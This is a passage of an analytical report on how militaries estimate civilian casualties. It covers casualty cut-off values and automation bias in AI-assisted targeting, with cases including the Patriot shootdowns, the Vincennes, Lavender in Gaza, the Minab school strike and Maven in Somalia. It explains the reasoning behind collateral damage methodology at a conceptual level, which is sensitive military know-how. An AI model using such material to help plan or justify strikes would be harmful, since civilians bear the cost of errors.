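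### From weapon effects to a number of deaths

Analysts start with a radius for each weapon, the distance from the target within which it could harm people or buildings. The radius covers the reach of the weapon's effects, plus an allowance for how far the weapon might miss and how far off the target's coordinates might be. To combine those two errors, analysts square each one, add the squares and take the square root. If 90 per cent of bombs land within 6 metres of the aim point and 90 per cent of target locations are accurate to within 8 metres, the combined error is √(6² + 8²) = 10 metres.

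The analysts then draw the radius around the target and look for homes, schools and other civilian objects inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. If there are any, the estimate is "high" and they go on to the next of five levels.

| Level | What analysts do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Confirm that someone has identified the target, and search within one large radius that covers almost every non-nuclear weapon |
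| 2 | Use a radius for precision-guided weapons |
| 3 | Use a radius for the particular type of weapon and fuse |
| 4 | Restrict how the weapon is used, for example by setting it to explode underground or inside the target, and consider how nearby buildings are constructed |
| 5 | Estimate how many civilians the attack will kill or injure |

At the first three levels, a "low" result means that an unprotected person standing at the nearest civilian object would have less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. People may still be hurt, because if ten people each had an independent 5 per cent chance, there would be a 40 per cent chance of at least one serious wound.

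Because analysts stop at the first "low" result, they give less scrutiny to a map that omits a house than to one that shows a house that no longer exists. When a house is missing, the analysis may end at level one or two, before anyone has counted people, whereas a house that no longer exists leads the analysts to another level, where someone may notice the mistake. The published radii are rounded up for caution, but that does little to protect people in a house the analysts don't know about.

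At level five, analysts use tables of how many people to expect in each type of building, and replace those figures with recent observations when they have them. In simplified form, counting only deaths, the calculation is

expected deaths = affected floor area × people per unit of area × share of those people killed

Suppose two houses next to a rocket store have a combined floor area of 400 square metres, and the table gives three people per 100 square metres at night, or 12 people in total. If analysts expect the weapon to kill a third of them, the estimate is 4 deaths. If displaced relatives have moved in and 36 people now sleep there, the same calculation gives 12 deaths.

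Occupancy figures can be poor. Marc Garlasco, who worked on US targeting for the 2003 Iraq war and later advised the Dutch organisation PAX, told Defense Daily that planners had used old census figures, which biased their models. Analysts' choices also affect the estimate. When nearby buildings differ in strength, analysts may base the calculation on the nearest or the weakest, and choosing the weakest can produce a higher casualty estimate. The instruction tells them to be consistent and to brief the commander on their assumptions.

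When time is short, aircrew or controllers on the ground may make a spoken "field" estimate instead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a "degraded mode" that can increase the risk. A reviewer who sees only the final figure can't tell whether it came from a trained analyst with recent footage or from a pilot over the radio.

### What an estimate leaves out

The 2015 instruction makes identifying the target the first question to answer before any attack, but does not make it the estimator's job. A footnote cites feedback from operations that most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentified targets.

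The chance that a target has been misidentified can matter more than any detail of the calculation. Suppose a strike on a suspected rocket store is estimated to kill 4 civilians, all in neighbouring houses, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the building is a home where 20 more people would die. The expected number of deaths is then 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 6. A reviewer who checks only the arithmetic behind the 4 will miss this risk, because the arithmetic is correct.

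Estimates also exclude people whose presence analysts can't predict, such as pedestrians and drivers. They assume the weapon works as designed and leave out secondary explosions, such as when a bomb sets off stored ammunition. The instruction acknowledges that blast debris has proved a significant danger to civilians, but that its effects "have not been characterized".

The instruction does not require an estimate for some weapons, including tank guns and aircraft guns of up to 105 millimetres. A file may therefore lack a number because nobody calculated one, not because the expected harm is zero.

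Damage estimates also largely leave out later harm from lost services. Large power lines that serve civilians count as protected objects, but an attack expected to damage one can still be rated "5 Low" if nothing else is at risk. If a hospital then loses electricity and patients die over the following weeks, the estimate will not have included those deaths.

### From approval limit to acceptable number

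Under the 2015 instruction, an attack was "5-High" and counted as a sensitive target if its casualty estimate exceeded the casualty cut-off value. Commanders took this value from the rules for each operation. The value determined who could approve the attack, not whether the attack was lawful.

According to Defense Daily, the idea of fixed limits on civilian deaths followed a failed attempt to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar on 7 October 2001. A military lawyer stopped the drone strike because nobody could prove that four people near him were not civilians. US commanders then wanted limits agreed in advance, and set one of 30 for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Later limits depended on the target. Peter Gersten, a former deputy commander of the coalition against Islamic State, gave the examples of 30 for Osama bin Laden and, typically, zero for a low-level commander.

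Gersten's account shows how such a limit can come to define what is acceptable. He said commanders wanted a general to be able to reason, "NCV value of 6. There's 4. I'm in," where NCV is the military abbreviation for the cut-off value. Under this reasoning, an estimate below the limit comes close to determining the decision, rather than only allowing the general to make it. Yet 4 deaths could be excessive if the target has little military value, and 7 might not be if it is very important.

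A limit can also affect how carefully people examine an estimate. With a limit of 10, a planner who gets 11 has more reason to change the plan or recheck the assumptions than one who gets 9. Choosing a smaller bomb reduces the danger to civilians, but finding a reason to assume that fewer people are at home lowers only the estimate.

Sending an attack to a higher level does not guarantee closer scrutiny either. Gersten recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of US Central Command, to ask for authority to exceed a limit. Austin told him to do what he thought best "100 times out of 100". This is one officer's memory of urgent strikes, and Gersten also said discussions could take hours when there was time.

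The Pentagon stopped using cut-off values in 2018, saying they were neither effective nor useful. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued that a limit forces commanders to discuss civilian casualties before a campaign. Chris Woods of Airwars said there was strong evidence that lower limits led to less civilian harm. However, comparing harm under different limits could mislead, because commanders may raise limits when fighting moves into crowded cities, where more civilians would die anyway. David Deptula, a retired general, objected that a limit of zero goes far beyond the law and gives the enemy more time to commit atrocities.

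An experiment could test whether a cut-off value changes officers' views of acceptable harm. Researchers could describe the same attack to two groups, tell one that the limit is 5 deaths and the other that it is 30, and ask how many would be excessive. None of the experiments described so far did this.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

A Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily that it was generally not practical to measure how well a particular estimation tool reduces civilian casualties, because so many other factors affect them. Larry Lewis, who helped write a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed, saying such measurements were practical and necessary given the differences between predicted and actual harm.

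Garlasco said the Pentagon had not reconciled the two sets of numbers in more than 20 years. The US military had done on-the-ground investigations of strikes in Afghanistan, but he said it stopped in 2015. He pointed out that the errors could run in both directions, so forces sometimes hold back unnecessarily and sometimes attack when they should use less force.

In a well-documented failure in Mosul on 17 March 2017, a US aircraft dropped a guided bomb on a building to kill two snipers on its second floor. The bomb had a delayed fuse, which the 2015 instruction treats as a good way to contain a weapon's effects. It killed the snipers but also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died.

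The officer who approved the strike did not know these people were inside. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. The investigating officer concluded that the approving officer would have refused the attack if he had known. The strike involved two of the omissions described above, unseen occupants and a secondary explosion. However, the records conflict on whether the information available beforehand pointed to a high risk, so the strike is not a clear test of a low forecast.

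Cases like this show how an estimate can fail, but not how often. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* warns that focusing on operations that went wrong can distort the sense of scale. Relying on an armed force's own count can distort it in the opposite direction.

Suppose an air force carries out 1,000 strikes, each forecast to kill no civilians, and 50 of them do. Investigators visit 60 sites, mostly because residents have reported deaths, including all 50 where civilians died. The forecast was wrong at 83 per cent of the sites they visited, but in only 5 per cent of all strikes. If the air force relies on aerial video and recognises deaths at only five sites, it will calculate an error rate of 0.5 per cent. Visiting a random sample of all strikes would avoid both distortions.

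The approval limit favors attacks whose civilian deaths have been underestimated, so a method that is accurate on average across all proposals can be too low for the attacks that go ahead. Suppose planners propose 100 attacks, each of which would kill 10 civilians on average, and the method estimates 5 deaths for half of them and 15 for the other half. The average estimate is exactly right. But if the force carries out only the attacks with an estimate of 10 or less, it will forecast 250 deaths and cause about 500.

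A bad outcome does not by itself show that the decision was unreasonable. *Outcome Bias and Expertise* (Broude and Levy, 2019) explains that investigators must judge the decision on the information available at the time. Checking a method's accuracy is a separate exercise and does not involve blaming anyone.

### Disagreement about how many deaths are too many

Even a perfect forecast of civilian harm would not settle whether that harm is excessive. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested how reliably people apply proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academics in law and moral philosophy from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. They read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much civilian harm would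 be legitimate in each.

The academics and officers, unlike the public, responded well to the factors that should affect the answer. But neither group came reasonably close to agreeing on how many civilian deaths were acceptable. Israeli officers accepted fewer than American officers did.

Thoughtful people can value a military gain differently, so these results don't show that anyone was biased. Written scenarios also leave out much of what a commander would know, although everyone in the study had the same information. The disagreement was wide enough that a follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, concluded there is serious doubt about whether experts can give practical guidance on such cases.

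Commanders differ in how many civilian deaths they would accept for a target, so the same error in a damage estimate can change one commander's decision but not another's. A commander who would accept up to 3 deaths should refuse the attack whether the estimate is 4 or 12, and one who would accept 20 could approve it either way, but the difference changes the decision of a commander whose limit is 8. An officer with no clear idea of how many deaths would be excessive might rely on the cut-off value because it is the only number available.

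Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute concludes that armed forces should concentrate on precautions before an attack and on investigating civilian harm afterwards. This would help correct factual errors, such as those from an old census, but it would not settle a dispute between two commanders who agree on the facts and disagree about whether 8 deaths are too many.

### Whether numbers narrow judgement

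In *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey worries that officers will treat moral and legal judgements about civilian harm as calculations. She argues that decision support systems extend a longer trend of turning complex judgements into thresholds and statistical models, such as the cut-off value for civilian casualties. As officers rely more on such outputs, they may do less of the ethical and legal reasoning expected of them under the law. In her view, the speed and scale of AI increase this danger and can add to an illusion of precision.

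Dorsey accepts that these systems can improve awareness of a situation and sometimes help to protect civilians, but she objects that harm not captured in the number can be overlooked. If a commander sees "4 deaths" and nothing about the hospital's electricity supply, the deaths are likely to dominate the discussion. The ICRC is also concerned that the assumptions built into machine-learning systems become harder to show to users as the systems grow more complex.

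The main defense of numerical estimates is that people can check them. If an analyst writes that 12 people live in two houses, a colleague can verify it, whereas "civilian risk is acceptable" offers nothing specific to test. Another Defense Daily article presents the argument that recalibrating the method would correct systematic underestimates and give commanders more freedom where estimates have been too high. A common method also helps different headquarters treat similar attacks alike, which is one of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's reasons for having one.

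Removing the numbers would not necessarily lead to the careful reasoning Dorsey wants. Gersten also dislikes attempts to quantify proportionality, but he would instead trust commanders' trained judgement and give lawyers less say. The officers in De Wijze and colleagues' study disagreed widely, so two commanders relying on judgement alone could apply very different standards without either noticing.

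Still, the reply depends on someone checking the estimates. Consistency doesn't help if every headquarters uses the same outdated census, and a commander who sees only the total can't question the written assumptions behind it. The 2015 instruction partly addresses this by requiring that commanders be told the assumptions and uncertainties behind measures to reduce the damage. The case for numbers is strong if an armed force shows its assumptions and compares its forecasts with outcomes, but Dorsey's criticism largely holds if it does neither.

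### When 12 and 4 become 8

Suppose a reviewer expects an attack to kill 12 civilians, the software's estimate is 4, and the cut-off for referring the decision to a higher authority is 10. Based on the reviewer's own estimate, the decision would be referred. If the reviewer gives the two estimates equal weight, the result is 8 and the local commander can decide.

A weight well below one half on the software's estimate is enough to produce this change. If that weight is w, the final estimate is 12 − 8w, which is no longer above the limit once w reaches 0.25. The weight of 0.3 that people typically give to advice would result in an estimate of 9.6, and the 0.44 from the pathology experiment would result in 8.5.

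Whether 8 is an improvement depends on why the two figures differ.

| Reason for the difference | Best estimate | Effect of settling on 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are equally accurate, with unrelated errors | 8 | Correct, and the decision properly stays local |
| The software used old figures and missed displaced families | 12 | Wrong, and the attack misses a review it should have had |
| The reviewer counted people in a house that is now empty | 4 | Still too high, but avoids an unnecessary referral |

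Even in the first case, the local commander should not treat 8 as certain. If each estimate has a typical error of 4 deaths, the combined estimate has a typical error of 2.8. If errors are normally distributed and nothing else is known about the attack, there is about a one in four chance that the true expected number is above 10. A rule that uses only the central estimate treats this attack the same as one where everybody is confident of 8.

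In the second case, averaging makes no sense because the two numbers are not rough measurements of the same thing. The reviewer knows that 36 people sleep in the houses, and the software's figure is based on 12, so splitting the difference would leave out half of the extra deaths. In the third case, the reviewer should discard the 12 altogether.

We do not know how often each case occurs in practice. None of the experiments described so far randomly varied a damage estimate and measured how much it changed a military reviewer's own estimate, so the equal weighting here is only illustrative. The harm from a missed referral is also uncertain. It would be small if the higher level approved every request, as Gersten remembers, and large if a fresh reviewer would have asked who was living in the houses.

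The reviewer can often find the source of a disagreement over the estimate by changing one input at a time. If the software's estimate rises from 4 to 12 when the reviewer enters 36 occupants instead of 12, the disagreement is about how many people live in the houses, and new footage may settle it.

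## Accident inquiries and wartime reports

Inquiries into real attacks cover conditions that experiments leave out, such as orders, broken communications and months of routine, but they are worse at showing what a reviewer would have decided without the software. The fullest official records concern two air defence accidents that the governments involved investigated, publishing part of their findings. Most public knowledge of the use of AI in Gaza, Iran and Somalia comes from journalists and anonymous officials.

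### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system. Its radar tracks objects and its software classifies them, for instance as aircraft or incoming missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait on 23 March. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so the crew on the ground believed they were the target. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, received no reply and fired. They had about a minute to decide.

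In findings published in 2004, the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry said the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was too broad, because it covered weapons from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to use. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace. Their instructors had covered generic threats but not how to spot a false alarm, and had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

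The board thought that if the crew had held their fire, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the software to reclassify it. The crew could therefore have checked the software's label by waiting, though they might have been killed if the label had been right.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses Patriot as its example of a commission error. The crew did act on a wrong output, but it is less clear that they relied on it too much. Almost nothing they could see contradicted the label, and the missing reply seemed to confirm it. The broad definition, the missing data and the training explain more of the error than any lapse in the crew's thinking.

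On 2 April, another battery's software classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the crew was ordered to ready its launchers while the system was in automatic mode, and the system fired without anyone deciding to shoot. Patriot was then firing automatically rather than recommending a shot to a reviewer, so there was no human judgement for it to bias.

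The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot crews had engaged nine ballistic missiles. If every sortie had passed within range of a Patriot radar and the software had mislabelled one in 10,000 as a missile, the software would have reported about four false missiles in addition to the nine real ones. Despite that low error rate, nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been wrong.

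### The Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar tracks and displays them to the crew, was right in this case. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry, examined the ship's recordings, which showed an aircraft climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code.

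Crew members told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards them and had sent a code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. He had only minutes to decide while also fighting Iranian gunboats, and he had been warned about F-14s at the airport the airliner had left. He gave the order to fire. Fogarty concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack might have led the crew to distort the data without realising it.

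Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita treat this as a case of bias against automation. The crew acted against a correct indication, which is the opposite of the error in the Tornado case. But Fogarty did not describe the crew as having weighed the data and decided to distrust it. The ship's large screens did not display altitude, so someone had to read it from a small console and compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

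Some later analysts also think that Aegis had reassigned the airliner's first track number to another aircraft, which really was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have received accurate data about that other aircraft. If they are right, part of the fault lay in how the system numbered its tracks, and algorithm aversion can't explain the whole error.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

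The Gospel reportedly proposes buildings to attack, while Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The main public account is by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, in +972 Magazine and Local Call. For *Lavender* (2024), he interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

Sources said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. The army approved its use after staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found about 90 per cent correct. One officer said he then spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that rate, one person could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours. If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those marked were not militants.

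Checking a person's sex catches only one kind of mistake. According to Abraham's sources, Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants and people who had taken over a militant's phone. Many of them were presumably men, so they would have passed the check.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, because the military was describing the system's purpose and the army's rules, while the officers were describing daily practice. The military has not published records that would settle the matter.

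The officers said that the army did not require them to look at the raw intelligence behind Lavender's marks. If their account is accurate, orders explain the short reviews better than automation bias does. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer the term "wrongful use" for such cases, and it fits a procedure that left out the evidence. Some analysts may also have trusted Lavender too much, but the 20-second length of a review isn't enough to tell whether they did.

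Less is known about how analysts reviewed the Gospel's proposals. Sources for Abraham's earlier article, *A mass assassination factory* (2023), said superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said AI had helped the army go from producing about 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. The military described its goal as a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. High agreement would be reassuring only if the analysts had reached their conclusions before seeing the recommendation.

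Later reporting gave more weight to the rules that commanders set. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve attacks that each endangered up to 20 civilians. In earlier conflicts, officers often had to conclude that no civilians would be hurt, and they could rarely risk ten or more. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces had acted lawfully. Under the new order, a reviewer who checked every label perfectly could still have approved an attack estimated to kill 15 civilians.

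The estimates were also doubtful. Abraham's sources said software took the number of people who lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had left. If half had left, a house with ten residents was counted as holding five. The New York Times similarly described a model that relied on mobile phone use across a wider area instead of surveillance of the building.

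This method can give the wrong number for a house even if the figure for the neighbourhood is exact. Families tend to leave or stay together, so a house of ten may hold ten people or nobody. Abraham's sources also said that the army often attacked men after a tracking system showed that they had come home. Even where half the neighbourhood had left, a man still sleeping at home probably had his family with him, so the true number in a targeted house of ten was likely to be closer to ten than to five. A building with 30 residents would count as 15 and fall within a limit of 20, although an attack might kill all 30. These accounts do not show that officers made their own estimates and then moved them towards the software's, and they may have had no other number.

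### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of US and Israeli strikes on Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that at least 165 pupils, teachers and parents were killed and that between 170 and 264 pupils were present. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) puts the death toll at 175 or more, a figure The New York Times (2026) attributes to Iranian officials.

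Within two weeks, officials told journalists that a preliminary US military investigation had found American forces responsible. The Washington Post (2026), whose sources included people familiar with the use of AI in the war, reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. As far as anyone has shown, the misleading output was therefore an old database entry that listed the building as a military facility.

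The entry had once been reasonable. Satellite images from 2013 showed the school and a Revolutionary Guard base as parts of one compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike*. Images from 2016 showed a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times investigation, explains how the error persisted. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool not linked to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The main database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

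The same account says that planners used seven-year-old images, which would date from about 2019, three years after the fence first appeared. A reviewer who studied them closely might have seen that the building no longer belonged to the base, though a fence and a second gate would not prove that it was a school. If someone saw in those images only what the entry had led them to expect, the label influenced the review much as an AI label might. But it is not publicly known who opened the images or what they noticed.

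It remains unproven that AI helped choose the school as a target. The Decoder cites reports that Maven suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but it does not say that the school was one of them. AI could have contributed without choosing the site. Software that draws on an outdated database can repeat the database's mistakes, and a reviewer who sees the same label in two places may take the second as confirmation. A system that produces targets faster than staff can check them also leaves less time for each one. Both explanations are plausible here, but no public evidence supports either.

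The speed of the operation may have mattered, whether or not AI was the reason for it. The New Arab reports that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began. Target vetting, described earlier, is optional under US procedures, and it is unclear whether Central Command, which ran the operation, used it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

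Some targeting specialists draw the opposite lesson from the case and want more automation. Software that compared the target list with public maps could have flagged the building for review. The warning would help only if the reviewer had time to act on it and authority to remove the target.

The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the Pentagon's findings. According to Egypt Independent, investigators had reportedly submitted their work in April, but members of Congress had still not received it more than four months after the strike. In September, PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) attributed that conclusion to the internal inquiry and said US officials had known within hours that their forces were responsible. PressTV is Iranian state media, so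 its claim about the inquiry's conclusion needs confirmation from the report itself. Bad data is the best-supported explanation, because what officials have told several news organisations is consistent with an old entry that was not corrected.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, an intelligence report about a Chinese ship's supposed nuclear cargo circulated in the US military and nearly led US forces to board the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Four sources told CNN that armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*.

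The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command, who had given a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined this with public information and intercepted signals, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. The report looked like those the receiving officers were used to relying on, and its format hid the chatbot's role.

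The analyst may have accepted the chatbot's answer without comparing it with the cargo list, which would be weak automation bias. Confirming this would require knowing what the list said and whether the analyst had the expertise to spot the mistake. If the officers did not know that the conclusion came from a chatbot, they can't have trusted it for that reason. In that case they trusted a colleague and a familiar format, and had no reason to question the conclusion as they might have questioned a chatbot's answer.

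Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and stopped the operation. By then, several people had acted on the report. The late check is weak evidence that similar errors would be found in routine targeting, because a plan to board a Chinese ship is likely to attract senior attention, while a warehouse on a list of 1,000 targets may not.

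One source called the intelligence report "entirely false", but CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the information about the cargo originated, responded to CNN's questions. It was also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports intelligence experts' concern that the US government has no single set of standards for verifying what such tools produce.

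### Maven in Somalia and Syria

Project Maven, the programme that led to the Maven Smart System, trained software to recognise objects in drone video. According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, the US military introduced the software in Somalia in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, compared alleged American strikes there before and after that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures.

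| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of deaths more than tripled, but most of the rise came with more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore correspond to the increase in strikes, and about 19 to the increase in deaths per strike.

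The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be chance. The share rose by about 6 percentage points, from about 9 of 64 strikes (one in seven) to about 31 of 153 (one in five). If the strikes are treated as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs roughly from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 17. A few strikes that each killed many people could also account for much of the increase in deaths per strike.

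Maven was meant to find more targets and speed up targeting, so it could have contributed to the number of strikes. But the rules for strikes changed in the same year. Shabibi reports that shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders no longer needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and officers further down the chain could approve strikes. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) describes the same changes. Either looser rules or faster software could have produced both more strikes and more deaths per strike.

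The timing helps somewhat to tell them apart. US Africa Command counted 35 strikes in Somalia in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 28 in the first months of 2019, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). Most of 2017 came before Maven. The count rose by about a third in 2018, Maven's first full year, and the pace increased sharply only in 2019. The software may have taken a year to become useful, but a change in the fighting or in commanders' priorities would fit the figures just as well.

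More recent figures suggest that policy has a strong influence on the number of strikes. Oladipo cites the think tank New America, which counted 144 strikes in the first year of Trump's second term. That is more than half the total for his entire first term, which was a record. A president's decision to fight harder can produce a surge in strikes without any new software, although Maven had also improved by then.

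The groups collecting data on strikes also changed during the period after Maven's arrival. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. Amnesty International was also investigating strikes in Somalia by early 2019. More thorough monitoring would raise the number of recorded deaths even if the strikes had stayed the same.

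Airwars' totals also depend on which strikes it includes. The same page lists 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions in the whole campaign since 2007, but the November comparison lists at least 104 in four years. The comparison presumably includes strikes with weaker evidence of American involvement, or deaths that Airwars added later.

Other counts of civilian casualties in Somalia are far lower. Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump’s Secret War in Somalia* (2019) cites New America's count of 2 to 18 since 2017. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reports that Africa Command acknowledged two deaths in total, while Airwars counted 71 to 139 since 2007.

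Africa Command's official count of civilian deaths was too low at one point. It announced that a strike near El Buur in April 2018 had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, but admitted a year later that two of the dead were a woman and a child (The Intercept, 2019). It attributes many other allegations to al-Shabaab, the armed group it was fighting, which it says circulated old or doctored footage and forced residents to make false claims. That could make the independent counts too high, but it doesn't show that the command's own count is complete.

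Manson reports that Maven's first models had a detection accuracy below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain, and at times below 10 per cent. These figures are not specific to Somalia, where the models may have done better because developers had first trained them on Somali footage. We also cannot infer from a poor detection rate how many deaths resulted, since an analyst can discard a false detection.

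Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon's secrecy makes it almost impossible to isolate AI's role. He also finds no evidence for the claim that Maven reduced harm. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company's technology is critical to protecting civilians, but gave no figures in the published response. Someone with access to the records could compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. The comparison would have to account for the type of target and its surroundings, because commanders may have used Maven for the hardest cases.

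Shabibi also describes in more detail a strike during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

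If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road, but someone still had to decide that the people in it were a threat. The detection, coming in the middle of a raid, may have made that conclusion more tempting, but so may the vehicle's closeness to the compound and the speed of events. A test that scored only whether the software found the vehicle would count this case as a success.

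### What the missing logs could show

The Vincennes had recorded its data, so the inquiry could separate what the system displayed from what the crew believed. Without the tapes, investigators would have had to rely on several sailors' memories of a descending aircraft, and might have blamed the radar. No comparable public record exists for Gaza, Minab, Barisha or the Chinese ship. These cases can still show that an error was possible and sometimes where it entered the process, as with the unlinked database in Minab, but not how often reviewers relied too much on an output or whether they would have decided differently without it.

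A useful log would record the output as it appeared on the screen, any judgement the reviewer had already made, the evidence they opened and their final decision, with the time of each. A 20-second approval looks the same from outside whether the reviewer had studied the target for an hour the day before, skipped footage that was one click away, or had orders to confirm only the person's sex. Of these, only skipping the footage points to automation bias.

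For Minab, a log could show whether the school was on a list Maven produced and whether anyone had opened the old images. For the Chinese ship, it could show what the analyst checked before sending the report. Logs would also need to cover the reports that nobody questioned, since journalists tend to hear about an error only after it has killed someone or nearly started a war. An armed force that logged only failed attacks could not tell whether reviewers had checked any more carefully in successful ones.

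Even a complete log can record only that a reviewer opened a photograph for eight seconds, not whether the reviewer took in what it showed. An armed force could test whether the algorithm's output changed the decision by giving old cases to new reviewers without the output and comparing their answers with the original ones. It would also have to be careful about how it used the logs, because reviewers who expect their superiors to count clicks have a reason to open every photograph, whether or not they look at it.

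## Tests of ways to reduce the bias

Researchers have tested several ways to stop people following wrong advice, mostly on students, online participants and doctors. A measure is useful to an armed force only if it helps reviewers tell wrong outputs from right ones. If it just makes them reject more outputs, right or wrong, they will catch some wrong labels but also dismiss more correct warnings about civilians.

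### Judging before seeing the output

The software can't influence an estimate that reviewers record before seeing its output, so the commander gets a second opinion. The order of the material also seems to matter. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants saw an anchor before the background facts and others saw it afterwards. On average, estimates covered 51 per cent of the distance from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came first, and 68 per cent when the facts came first. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the paper gives a standardised difference of 0.52 but its means and standard deviations imply about 0.8. Each participant gave only one estimate, so the experiment can't show whether recording an earlier one adds protection.

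In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) directly tested the effect of making a first attempt. They gave 130 online participants two well-known puzzles, including the bat-and-ball question described earlier.

| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 33.0% |
| ChatGPT available from the start | 48.8% |
| Own attempt first, then ChatGPT | 66.7% |

Only 38.5 per cent of the last group's first attempts were correct, so most of their advantage appeared after ChatGPT became available. They also consulted it about twice as often as the group that had it from the start. This could only help because ChatGPT's answers were always right, but with wrong advice the same habit might have led to more mistakes. The experiment shows that trying first can make people use good advice more, but it did not test whether they resist bad advice. The researchers excluded 17 people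 whose accounts of using ChatGPT did not match their behaviour, which could have skewed the comparison.

The main drawback of unaided damage estimates is the time they take. If each one takes ten minutes, a team with 60 cases a day needs ten hours a day to make them. The team could make them only for cases near the casualty cut-off value, but the software's figure would then determine which cases are near it. Choosing cases at random would avoid this problem.

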